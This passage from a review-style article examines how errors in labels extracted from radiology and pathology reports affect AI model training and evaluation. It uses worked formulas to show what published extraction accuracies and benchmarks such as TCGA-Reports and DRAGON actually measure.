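The rules also failed on some simple negations. One MIMIC-CXR report concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the CheXpert labeller marked the X-ray as showing pneumonia. It probably applied "no" to the consolidation but not to the pneumonia. Newer labellers learned from examples instead of following rules. CheXbert (2020) learned from a mixture of automatic labels and expert annotations. CheX-GPT learned from labels written by GPT-4, so it could copy GPT-4's mistakes.

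### Report labels compared with image readings

Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, separated the errors of the labeller from those that are already in the report. One group of radiologists labelled 1,000 chest X-ray studies from the images alone. Another group labelled the same studies from the reports alone. The precision and recall below treat the image readings as correct:

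| Finding | Found on images | Found in reports | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Enlarged heart | 121 | 37 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Consolidation | 143 | 257 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Foreign body or medical device | 186 | 81 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Although the comparison involved no software, the two groups disagreed in 433 of the 1,000 studies about whether anything was abnormal. The row for devices is the easiest to interpret because a pacemaker is hard to mistake for anything else. Devices mentioned in the reports were almost always visible, but the reports mentioned fewer than half of the visible devices. Two radiologists reviewed some of the disagreements and attributed most of them to reports leaving out devices, unchanged findings and signs of ageing that did not matter to the treating doctor.

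By contrast, the reports mentioned consolidation more often than the images appeared to show it. Some of the extra mentions were probably of borderline shadows, which a doctor may report to be safe.

The researchers then ran the CheXpert labeller on the same reports. It marked 240 hearts as enlarged, while radiologists reading the reports found 37, and only 13% of its positive labels matched theirs. It did much better for "any abnormality", with an F1 of 0.83. Olatunji and colleagues conclude that the labeller's findings represent 55.6% of those on the images. That figure appears to be the reports' recall (0.67) multiplied by the labeller's F1 (0.83), which does not give a share of findings. They did not compare the labeller's output directly with the image readings.

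Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, repeated the comparison on 500 studies from CheXpert. Five radiologists labelled the images, and the majority decided. Another radiologist labelled the conclusions of the reports without seeing the images. The average kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on whether uncertain labels counted as wrong or right. The direction of the disagreements varied by finding:

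| Finding | Positive on the image only | Positive in the report only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Widened outline of the heart and central chest | 223 | 5 |
| Enlarged heart | 101 | 15 |
| Atelectasis | 75 | 31 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 26 | 49 |
| Pleural effusion | 11 | 65 |

The 223 cases in the top row are probably weak evidence about the reports. The radiologist who labelled the reports had instructions to mark only the most specific finding, so for an enlarged heart he or she left the broader category blank, while the image readers marked both.

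Some enlarged hearts are missing from the reports themselves, as in the comparison by Kobayashi and colleagues. Patients in intensive care have many X-rays in a row, and radiologists often don't mention the heart again unless it has changed. Some reports also described the heart in the findings section but not in the conclusion, which was the only part used for labelling.

For effusion and oedema, the report may be a better source than an image reading. Radiologists who had earlier X-rays could write that an effusion had "decreased" but was still there. The image readers, who had a single X-ray and no history, found the remaining fluid too faint to identify. An image reading is therefore a useful check on a report, but it can also be wrong.

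Jain, Smit and colleagues also built a labeller, VisualCheXbert, that predicts what the image shows instead of what the report states. They trained an image model on CheXpert's labels, ran it on the MIMIC-CXR images and trained a BERT model to predict the image model's output from the matching reports. A final statistical step adjusted each label based on the others. Against the image readings, VisualCheXbert had an average F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the CheXpert labeller.

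Much of this gain came from the widened chest outline, where F1 rose by 0.53, compared with an average of about 0.08 for the other seven findings. Applying a similar statistical adjustment to the old labeller's output gave an average F1 of 0.65, so learning directly from the text added only 0.03. The labels may be better for training, but like the inferred signs in Lunguage++, they no longer record what the doctor wrote.

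### An audit of two public collections

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to review 120 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists either agreed with the label or proposed another. The two figures in each cell are the shares of labels that each radiologist accepted:

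| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---:|---:|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All six | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

At least one radiologist disputed the label of 71 MIMIC-CXR images and 70 CheXpert images. The researchers then read the original reports for these images. The report supported the radiologist's answer in 61 of the 71 MIMIC-CXR cases and 64 of the 70 CheXpert cases. In most of the disputed cases, then, the doctor who wrote the report had been right and the labeller had misread it. (The published categories for MIMIC-CXR add up to 74 cases instead of 71, so the true share is somewhere between 82% and 86%.)

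This seems to contradict the two earlier studies, in which people who read the reports themselves still disagreed with the image readers. The choice of images probably explains the difference. Five of the six labels in the audit were positive findings, so the audit mainly caught false positives, which a labeller creates when it misreads a statement that a finding is absent. If a radiologist leaves out a finding, the label is blank, and the audit included few such images.

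The low overall agreement should also be read with some caution. With 20 images per label, one image changes a label's result by 5 percentage points. Using the same number of images for each label also gives rare, difficult labels as much weight as "no finding", the most common one. If we weight the labels by how often they occur in the researchers' version of MIMIC-CXR, agreement rises to roughly 70%.

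The result for lung cancer is partly due to a label the researchers renamed. CheXpert has no "lung cancer" label, so on a radiologist's advice they renamed "lung lesion" to "lung cancer". A lesion can be harmless, so a radiologist who rejected "lung cancer" might have accepted "lung lesion". The renaming can't explain the whole result, because the radiologists changed 18 of these labels to "no finding".

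The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. In most of these cases, one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the finding. Some of the disputed labels were therefore questionable regardless of how well the labeller worked.

### What newer labellers have improved

Language models have greatly reduced the errors made in extracting labels from reports. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) compared labels for CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, with a radiologist's annotations of 100 reports. The original labels had an F1 of 93.8% and those from GPT-5.4 had 95.1%. A majority vote among several models scored highest.

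*GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used a model called Doubao to label Merlin, a public collection of abdominal CT scans with about 25,000 reports. A radiologist checked 565 of the labels against the relevant sentences, in a sample that deliberately included extra positive and uncertain labels. Only 3 were clear false alarms, where Doubao had marked a finding as present and the radiologist judged it absent. Among the 289 sentences that contained a negation, there were 2 such errors. Misread negations were the main weakness in the audit by Rafferty and Rajan, but they were rare here.

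Hedged sentences were still difficult to label. Doubao agreed with the radiologist on 63.5% of them, and most of the errors were "uncertain" labels for findings that the radiologist considered settled. Using Claude Opus 4.7 with the same prompt raised the kappa for the whole sample from 0.55 to 0.65. Adding six rules to the prompt raised it to 0.84, but the researchers had derived those rules from errors in the same sample, so 0.84 is probably too high.

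A better labeller can't restore findings that the radiologist left out or remove differences in what hospitals consider worth reporting. When Chinese radiologists reread CT-RATE scans labelled positive for hiatal hernia (in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest), they judged that only 33.9% had a reportable hernia. A labeller could therefore label two hospitals' reports accurately and still give similar scans different labels.

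### When training tolerates wrong labels

An image model can learn something true from labels that are partly false. Suppose that images with a certain appearance show a finding with probability r. The labeller's sensitivity is a and its specificity is b, both measured against what the image really shows, so they include the radiologist's errors as well. The share of these images with a positive label is:

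q = a·r + (1 − b)(1 − r) = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1)·r

The model learns to predict q because it has only the labels. If a and b are the same for every kind of image, and a + b is greater than 1, q rises whenever r rises. The model's probabilities will be wrong, but it will still rank the images correctly from least to most likely to show the finding.

Researchers usually measure this ranking with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With enough data, purely random label errors would leave the AUC unchanged.

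In practice, data is limited, and the errors weaken the signal by multiplying it by a + b − 1. If a and b are both 0.95, this factor is 0.9 and little changes. If both are 0.6, it is 0.2, and the model needs far more images to detect the same pattern.

Systematic errors are different because a and b depend on something visible in the image. Suppose that radiologists mention 90% of enlarged hearts in outpatients but only 30% in intensive care, where tubes and wires appear on most X-rays. Two equally enlarged hearts will then have very different chances of a positive label. The model can learn to lower its score when it detects a tube, and more training data will reinforce this error.

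The same can happen between hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right (F1 0.993), probably because the collections differed in text markers, scanners and image processing. If developers combine data from hospitals that report hiatal hernia differently, a model could learn to recognise the hospital and reproduce its reporting habits.

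### Two training experiments

Li and colleagues damaged the Merlin training labels in several ways and measured the effect on an image model. They tested each version on unaltered labels:

| Change to the training labels | AUC |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.856 |
| All uncertain labels become "absent" | 0.828 |
| All uncertain labels become "present" | 0.785 |
| All uncertain labels become "present" or "absent" at random | 0.770 |
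| 40% of definite labels reversed at random | 0.529 |
| All definite labels reversed | 0.135 |

The bottom row matches the formula well. When every label is reversed, a and b are 0 and the model learns the opposite ranking, so the AUC should be about 1 − 0.856 = 0.144.

In theory, a model should still rank scans in the right order when 40% of its training labels are wrong, but the AUC fell almost to chance. Part of the reason is that some findings are rare. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a finding and 40% of all labels are flipped, 30 of those scans keep their positive label, while 380 of the 950 normal scans gain one. Only 7% of the positive labels are then correct. A collection of about 25,000 scans was evidently too small to compensate for this much noise.

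Li and colleagues conclude that their model is more robust to realistic uncertainty than to arbitrary errors. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the random reversals corrupt definite labels, while reassigning the uncertain labels leaves the definite ones intact. Their "uncertain" value also included findings that the report did not mention. Most of those were probably absent, which may be why changing "uncertain" to "absent" did the least harm.

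They also trained the same model on Merlin's official, curated labels. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.874 with Doubao's labels, so the automatic labels were at least as good for training in this case.

*Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) studied X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb from a German hospital. GPT-4o marked 25 to 29 labels per report as true, false or uncertain. A medical student corrected the labels in the test sets, which included 900 reports from a second hospital. GPT-4o got 98.1% to 99.0% of the labels right, depending on the body part and hospital. But with so many labels per report, it got every label right in only 71% to 86% of reports.

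GPT-4o was much worse at recognising uncertainty. Across the six test sets, 238 reports contained at least one uncertain label, and GPT-4o detected the uncertainty in 147 of them (62%). For the collarbone reports from the first hospital, it detected the uncertainty in 2 of the 9 reports that contained it.

The researchers then trained two image models for each body part, one treating every uncertain label as "present" and the other as "absent". The average AUCs were 0.80 and 0.81 for the collarbone, 0.80 and 0.80 for the elbow, and 0.76 and 0.78 for the thumb. None of the differences was statistically significant.

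This doesn't show that uncertain labels are harmless in training, because GPT-4o had marked only 765 labels as uncertain in the training and validation data, about 0.5% of the total. The two models therefore had nearly identical labels. How uncertain labels are treated could matter much more for findings that radiologists often hedge, such as pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Kreutzer and colleagues also did not train a model on human labels, so the effect of GPT-4o's other errors is unknown.

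### Testing a model against wrong labels

A larger training set can compensate for random label errors. Wrong labels in a test set make the measured score wrong, and adding more cases labelled the same way makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

We can calculate the size of the mistake. Let p be the prevalence, the share of images that really show the finding. The labeller has sensitivity a and specificity b, as before, and the image model has sensitivity s and specificity t. An image can have a positive label for two reasons:

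- It shows the finding and the labeller is right. This is a share p·a of all images.
- It doesn't show the finding and the labeller is wrong. This is a share (1 − p)(1 − b).

The model flags a share s of the images that show the finding and a share 1 − t of those that don't. We assume that its errors are independent of the labeller's once we know the truth. The observed sensitivity is the share of positive labels that the model also flags:

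observed sensitivity = [p·a·s + (1 − p)(1 − b)(1 − t)] / [p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

For a perfect model, s and t are both 1, and the formula reduces to p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)], which is the labeller's precision, or the share of its positive labels that are right. Even a perfect image model can therefore score no higher than the labeller's precision.

The table applies this to 10,000 images with a prevalence of 10%. The labeller finds all 1,000 true cases but adds some false ones:

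| Labeller's specificity | Correct positive labels | False positive labels | Observed sensitivity of a perfect model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 450 | 69% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 53% |

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this effect in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. Their abstract gives an observed sensitivity of about 53% for a labeller with 95% specificity, but their results section gives the same figure for 90% specificity. The formula supports the results section, so anyone who quotes the abstract will overstate the problem.

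For common findings, a labeller's missed cases do more damage than its false alarms. At a prevalence of 90%, a labeller with perfect specificity but only 90% sensitivity reduces a perfect model's observed specificity to 53%. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore suggest prompting the labeller to avoid false alarms when a finding is rare and missed cases when it is common.

Label errors can make even a good model look much less sensitive than it is. If the model and the labeller both have 95% sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence is 10%, the model's observed sensitivity is 66% and its observed specificity is 94.5%. A developer could easily conclude that the model misses too many cases and lower its threshold, which would add false alarms without solving a real problem.

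Even a labeller that looks excellent can distort the results for rare findings. In the audit, Doubao's labels had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 97.8%, excluding uncertain cases. A perfect image model tested against labels of this accuracy would have an observed sensitivity of 82% at a prevalence of 10%, but only 29% at 1%. The audit did not sample reports at random, so the real specificity may differ, and a difference of one percentage point would change the 29% figure considerably.

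### When the model and the labels share errors

The formula assumes independent errors, and under that assumption a good model looks worse than it is. If the model makes the same mistakes as the labels, it can look better. Chavoshi and colleagues give an example with a prevalence of 30%, a labeller with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and a model with 80% for both. The model's observed scores depend on how far the errors overlap:

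| Overlap between the errors | Observed sensitivity | Observed specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| As little as possible | 62% | 74% |
| Independent errors | 68% | 77% |
| As much as possible | 91% | 89% |

The paper gives 81.6% and 95.2% for the greatest overlap, but those figures use the model's positive and negative answers as denominators instead of the labeller's. The values in the table follow the paper's own definition. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% could therefore appear to have a sensitivity anywhere from 62% to 91%, even if the labeller's accuracy stayed the same.

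Training and test labels are likely to share errors when they come from the same hospital's reports. Suppose 300 of 1,000 intensive care X-rays show an enlarged heart, but the reports mention only 100. A model that has learned the radiologists' reporting habits might flag exactly those 100. Its sensitivity would be 100% against the report labels, but its real sensitivity would be 33%. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate clinical AI, warns that such shared errors can hide unfairness. If doctors have tended to miss a disease in one group of patients, a model that repeats the pattern will seem accurate for that group.

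Retraining on local data can create the same illusion. Li and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.705 on abdominal scans from a Chinese hospital, and retraining it on that hospital's scans and reports raised the AUC to 0.821. Part of this gain is probably real, but language models had extracted the labels from the same hospital's reports, so the retrained model may also have become better at predicting what the hospital's radiologists choose to write down.

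A separate reading of the test images by several radiologists, as in CheXpert's 500 studies, would expose omissions in the reports, but not disease that the images don't show, which the readers and the model would both miss. Only evidence from outside the image, such as a biopsy, an operation or a more sensitive scan, can reveal that disease. Such evidence is uncommon in at least one field. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of models that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth, examined 44 studies. In 34 of them, the reference standard was either a clinician's reading of the same image or unclear to the reviewers.

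## What published accuracy figures and benchmarks measure

An extraction score depends on the reports, the fields and the scoring rule as well as on the model, so it can mislead even when every reference answer is right. Shankar and colleagues published a review of nine studies of breast cancer pathology reports in May 2026, in which the best accuracies ranged from 87.7% to 97.4%. They warn against comparing these figures across studies.

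### What each percentage counts

Eight of the nine studies reported an accuracy for their best model:

| Best model | Task | What the figure counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| PubMedBERT, fine-tuned | 32 fields from Canadian synoptic reports | Answers identical to the reference text | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 fields from German cancer reports, about 7% of them on breast cancer | Average accuracy over the fields | 97% |
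| GPT-4o | 51 fields from scanned British reports | All answers | 96.1% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Whether any invasive cancer remained after chemotherapy | Reports | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Tissue examined, diagnosis and cancer type in US reports | Reports with every answer right | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | ER, PR and HER2 in 53 reports from TCGA | Answers that matched an existing table | 89% |
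| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 229 fields in 90 US synoptic reports | Stated facts that the model found | 87.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Pathology and ultrasound fields from South Korean patients | Average accuracy over the fields | 87.7% |

The ninth study, by Sushil and colleagues, gave an F1 score instead.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini both scored 87.7%, but this is a coincidence because the scores measure different things. GPT-3.5's score is an average across fields whose accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 98.2%. Gemini's is recall, which does not penalize invented values. GPT-2, the oldest generative model in the table, scored higher than Gemini because its task was a single yes-or-no question.

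The reference standards differ too. Annotators of the Canadian reports agreed with each other more than 99% of the time, while three of the studies published no formal measure of agreement. In the British study, GPT-4o helped set the answers it was scored against.

Even the number of reports studied is uncertain. The review gives a total of about 14,161, but this counts the 6,651 fields in the Gemini study as reports. Those fields came from 90 reports, which lowers the total to about 7,600. That total still includes all 2,931 patients in the South Korean study, although its accuracy figure was calculated from 340 of them.

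### How errors add up over a report

If a model gets each field right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n fields of a report right with probability pⁿ. The result falls quickly as the number of fields grows:

| Accuracy per field | 5 fields | 12 fields | 25 fields | 51 fields |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 77% | 54% | 28% | 7% |
| 98.6% | 93% | 84% | 70% | 49% |
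| 99.5% | 98% | 94% | 88% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

If 25 fields are each 98.6% accurate and errors are independent, about 70% of reports should be free of errors. With the same number of fields and the same accuracy, Mallick and Roy found that 73.3% of their mouth cancer reports had no errors. This is slightly higher, probably because errors cluster. A confusing report may produce three wrong answers, which leaves one report with errors instead of three.

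The same arithmetic applies to people. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, asked four questions about each of 294 breast pathology reports from the University of California, San Francisco. They took one annotator's answers as correct and compared a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a second annotator with them:

| Question | Llama | Second annotator |
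|---|---:|---:|
| Which tissues did the pathologist examine? | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Is there cancer, and on which side? | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| Which types of cancer are in the left breast? | 99.3% | 94.2% |
| Which types of cancer are in the right breast? | 96.6% | 95.2% |
| All four, if errors were independent | 90.8% | 73.1% |
| All four, as observed | 91.5% | 75.5% |

Each answer could have several parts. The two annotators agreed on 97.3% of the individual fields but disagreed on at least one field in a quarter of the reports.

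"Exact match" can therefore mean very different things. For the Canadian reports, it meant that one answer was identical to the reference text, while for Liu and colleagues it meant that everything extracted from a report was right. If the Canadian model's errors were independent, its 97.4% per answer would leave about 43% of reports with all 32 fields correct. That looks much worse than Liu and colleagues' 91.5%, but the Canadian model had far more to extract, so the figures don't show which model is better.

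In the British study *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports*, GPT-4o's accuracy of 96.1% over 51 fields works out to an average of two errors per report. In the report where it did worst, it got 88% of the fields right, which means about six errors. The errors were spread across reports roughly as chance would predict, so probably only about 13% of reports had none.

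When there are fewer fields to extract, accuracy drops less between individual fields and whole reports. *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy*, a review, cites a test on CT reports of lung cancer in which GPT-4 extracted 98.6% of tumour details correctly and got 96% of reports right, compared with 84.0% and 67% for ChatGPT.

The relevant accuracy figure depends on the use. For a researcher who needs only the grade, it is the accuracy for grade. A registry that calculates the stage of a breast cancer needs the T, N and M categories, the grade and three receptor results. If each of these seven items were 98.6% accurate, all seven would be right for about 91% of patients.

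### Averages and empty fields

A model can also earn much of its score from fields that the report leaves blank. Suppose that 100 reports are scored for lymphovascular invasion, and the model answers as follows:

| Correct answer | Reports | Model right | Model answers "not stated" instead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not stated | 70 | 70 | – |
| Absent | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Present | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The model's accuracy is 95% overall but 83% on the 30 reports that mention the finding. It found only one of the five cases of invasion.

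Macro-averaging exposes this failure by giving every possible answer equal weight. The F1 score is 0.97 for "not stated", 0.98 for "absent" and 0.33 for "present", so the macro F1 is 0.76.

Some researchers use "macro-averaged" for a different calculation, in which they average the accuracy of each field across all fields. The German study in the first table did this. This gives each field equal weight, but each field's accuracy still depends mostly on its common answers.

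An average over fields can also hide weak ones. *Extracting structured data from unstructured breast imaging reports with transformer-based models* gives the model BioGPT a mean score of 83.7 over 19 fields. Its scores ranged from 97.8 for simple cysts to 53.8 for whether a finding was stable. It scored 57.1 for echogenicity, the brightness of a lump on ultrasound, which helps a radiologist judge whether the lump is harmless. BioGPT had the highest mean of the six models, but BioMedBERT did better on several fields, including breast density on mammograms.

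In the British study, a report mentioned on average only 54% of the 51 fields. A program that entered "no mention" everywhere, or "negative" where that was not an option, would have scored about 46%. Three fields, including two for rare growth patterns of DCIS, did not come up in any of the 83 test reports.

This probably helped GPT-4o less than one might expect. If it had handled every empty field correctly and made all its errors on the other 54%, its accuracy on the stated facts would still have been about 93%. But it did make errors on empty fields. For comedonecrosis, a pattern of dead cells inside DCIS, it often answered "absent" when the report did not mention the finding, and its accuracy was 75.9%. The human annotator, who did not make this mistake, reached 98.8%.

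When a report does not state a field, weaker models can get it wrong far more often than right. No report mentioned pleomorphic lobular carcinoma in situ, a rare abnormality of the breast lobules, yet Llama 3.1 8B got that field right in only 31% of reports. A model that misses facts can therefore have the same average score as one that invents them. Publishing separate scores for stated and unstated fields would distinguish the two.

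### Synthetic cases and real reports

In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) tested seven models on two datasets. The first had 864 synthetic cases generated by a program, 445 of which contained a value for the field in question. The second had 90 real synoptic breast reports from one institution, for which experts had recorded 6,651 values, about 74 per report. Every model did worse on the real reports, by 11 to 32 percentage points.

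These drops compare two different measures. Accuracy on the synthetic cases includes credit for recognising that a passage contains no value. The experts had recorded only facts that were present in the real reports, so Hart and Bergamaschi could calculate recall but not accuracy in the same sense. Their paper also gives the recall on the synthetic cases, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Model | Recall, synthetic | Recall, real | Drop in recall (points) | Published drop (points) |
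|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 | 25.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 | 32.0 |

The drop shrinks by only one to four points, so the main finding holds. The synthetic test also understated the differences between the models, whose recall varied by less than 8 points on the synthetic cases and by 26 points on the real reports.

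Part of the drop may come from the test setup rather than the models' reading ability. The published examples of synthetic cases are short fragments, such as a field name followed by "Found number 4". With a real report, the system first had to extract the relevant passage by searching for fixed patterns, and a failure at that step would count against the model. An answer also had to match the recorded value exactly, so a correct answer worded differently may have been marked wrong.

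The synthetic scores are not entirely reliable either. The paper reports 21 false positives for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a specificity of 99.5% on the 419 cases without a value implies about two. This discrepancy matters little compared with a drop of 10 to 28 points, but it is a reason to ignore small differences between models on the synthetic test.

The real test has a larger gap, because it could not detect invented values. A model would have lost no points for filling in every blank field. Gemini's 87.7% reflects about nine missed facts per report, but does not measure how many false ones it added. Hart and Bergamaschi conclude that people must check the output, which seems right for any of these models.

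### Training on local reports

The highest score in the review came from a model trained and tested on reports from the same hospital group. Kwok and colleagues used 1,795 synoptic reports from Providence Health in British Columbia, 80% for training and 10% for the final test. According to Shankar and colleagues, the fine-tuned PubMedBERT scored 97.4%, while Mistral-Nemo, a much larger model that was prompted but not fine-tuned, scored 81.4%.

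Training probably accounts for much of this gap, but the scoring may have widened it. PubMedBERT marks words in the report, so a correct answer is likely to match the reference text exactly. A generative model's correct answer can be scored as wrong because it is worded differently. The choice of starting model also mattered, as BioMedRoBERTa reached only 89.4%.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence of the gain, because they tested the same model before and after fine-tuning. These are the shares of reports with every answer right:

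| Reports | Training reports | Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | GPT-4, zero-shot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast pathology | 391 | 42.9% | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Kidney pathology | 95 | 75.0% | 87.5% | 80.6% |
| Prostate MRI | 172 | 28.5% | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| Bone marrow pathology | 289 | 76.6% | 89.4% | 86.7% |

Fine-tuning took one to three hours on a single graphics processor, at a cost of less than $3. Between 43 and 100 training reports were enough to match the second annotator. For a hospital that cannot send reports to an outside company, this is an attractive option. It still needs care: with a learning rate ten times too high, the average fell from 89.3% to 5.0%. (The learning rate sets how much the model changes at each training step.)

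The title's "human level" refers to agreement with the first annotator. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements between the two annotators, they attributed 48.7% to human error and 39.4% to ambiguous reports. The second annotator's 75.5% on breast reports therefore does not measure how often a careful person is right. If the first annotator also labelled the training reports, the model could have learned that person's habits in ambiguous cases, an advantage that neither GPT-4 nor the second annotator had.

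These results also don't show how a fine-tuned model would perform at another hospital, because the reports came from two American academic centres and the models were trained on examples from the same collections. One result suggests the gains may not transfer easily. When Liu and colleagues trained a single model on all four kinds of report, it got 73.6% of kidney reports right, slightly less than Llama without any fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, because the test included only 72 kidney reports.

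### External validation and fairness

External validation means testing a system on reports from an institution that supplied none of its training data. Shankar and colleagues found it in only one of the nine studies they reviewed. Researchers in that study developed their instructions mainly on kidney reports, then tested GPT-4o on 53 breast reports from TCGA. Its answers matched the existing table of receptor results 89% of the time. Another study used reports from four hospitals in Calgary, but Shankar and colleagues did not count it as external validation because the training and test reports came from the same pool.

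A system's accuracy can change considerably when it is tested on reports from elsewhere. *Digital Registrar*, for example, was much less accurate on TCGA reports than on those from its own hospital. A hospital that adopts a published system should expect a different figure and measure accuracy on its own reports.

The review also checked whether studies addressed fairness, for example by reporting separate results for different groups of patients. One study reported its approach fully and six did not mention it. Fairness can matter even when a model only extracts what a doctor wrote. If patients from smaller hospitals more often have scanned or unusually worded reports, their extracted data will contain more errors, and a study that uses the data will describe these patients less accurately.

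Checking for this requires larger test sets. If a group makes up 10 of the 100 reports in a test set, one error changes the group's measured accuracy by 10 percentage points.

### How TCGA-Reports was built

Shared benchmarks should make scores easier to compare, since every team can use the same reports. Kefeli and Tatonetti (2024), in *TCGA-Reports*, created the largest public collection of this kind used in the studies here. They began with 11,108 scanned reports from TCGA and removed several groups before and after converting the pages to text:

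| What they removed | Number |
|---|---:|
| Patients with more than one report | 82 |
| Patients whose sample was not from a primary tumour | 399 |
| Patients without survival data | 72 |
| Placeholder forms for missing reports | 381 |
| Forms that recorded a discrepancy in the diagnosis | 212 |
| Poor scans | 14 |
| Multiple-choice and synoptic forms | 303 |

They chose Amazon's Textract for the conversion after comparing several OCR programs on 50 reports. They then deleted handwritten lines, which the software often misread, and more than 100,000 lines of headings and other text irrelevant to the diagnosis. The final collection has 9,523 reports on 32 types of cancer, including 1,034 on breast cancer.

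Most of these decisions are reasonable, but together they exclude much of what makes hospital archives difficult. The dataset has no patients with two conflicting reports, few checklists and no metastases sampled in place of the primary tumour. The researchers did not correct spelling, so some OCR errors remain. They also warn that the reports are old and may use outdated terms. A model's score on these reports is weak evidence of how it would handle "HER2-low" or the Edmonton laboratory's "Score 0+".

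Many institutions contributed reports, so the collection is more varied than one hospital's archive. It also includes each patient's age, sex and race where TCGA recorded them, so researchers could compare accuracy between groups. About 76% of the patients are white, 10% Black and 4% Asian.

TCGA-Reports supplies report text without a standard set of extraction questions and answers. Kefeli and Tatonetti tested it by training models to recognise cancer type, and the average AUC was 0.992. That is much easier than extracting a margin or HER2 result, because a report usually names the organ. Teams that want to test those fields have to write their own definitions and find or create the answers, so two scores "on TCGA" may measure very different things.

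Teams also differ in which reports they include. *Large multimodal model‐based standardisation of pathology reports with confidence* left out 36 of 635 colon cancer reports because they were poorly scanned. *SCRIPT*, which predicts patients' risk from 1,418 reports on three digestive cancers, kept only those that had converted without OCR errors. Its results apply to clean text, which hospitals working from old scans do not have.

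### What the Dutch benchmark covers

*The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP* defines the questions for each of its 28 tasks. Its reports come from five Dutch centres, and people annotated 24,021 of them by hand. Nearly all the tasks use radiology or pathology reports. The tasks include choosing which scans belong in a study, extracting measurements and determining a patient's outcome. Because every model faces the same tasks and scoring rules, two DRAGON scores can be compared more reliably than the results of two studies in the review.

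The benchmark was designed to help researchers assemble datasets, which limits what it measures. Its tasks require a model to classify a report, predict a number or mark words in the text, but not to write text. It therefore doesn't directly test whether a generative model can fill in a long form in valid JSON. Because each task has its own score, the results also don't show how often a model would get every fact about one patient right.

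All the reports come from five centres in one country. The centres provide some variety, but they share a language, a health system and probably many reporting conventions. For one task, a program labelled 4,990 development reports, so models trained on those labels may learn the program's mistakes.

### Public reports and older models

Anyone can download the TCGA reports, so a language model's training data may include them. It may also include the public tables that some researchers use as reference answers. Either could raise the model's score without making it better at reading new reports. The effect is hard to estimate because companies rarely publish a full list of their training data.

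Researchers can at least check for overlap in their own material. *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data* used lung cancer reports from two public websites, one for developing the prompt and one for testing it. Of the 1,024 test reports, 97 were also in the development set. The researchers removed these and another 153 that they judged invalid.

Private hospital reports largely avoid the problem, but outsiders can't check the answers. Neither Hart and Bergamaschi nor Liu and colleagues could publish their real reports because of patient privacy.

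Many published scores are also for models that few people would now choose. Shankar and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2025, so their review includes no model from 2026. *Application of a Natural Language Processing Framework for Data Extraction* (2026) tested ClinicalBERT, a 2019 model, and was published more than a year after submission.

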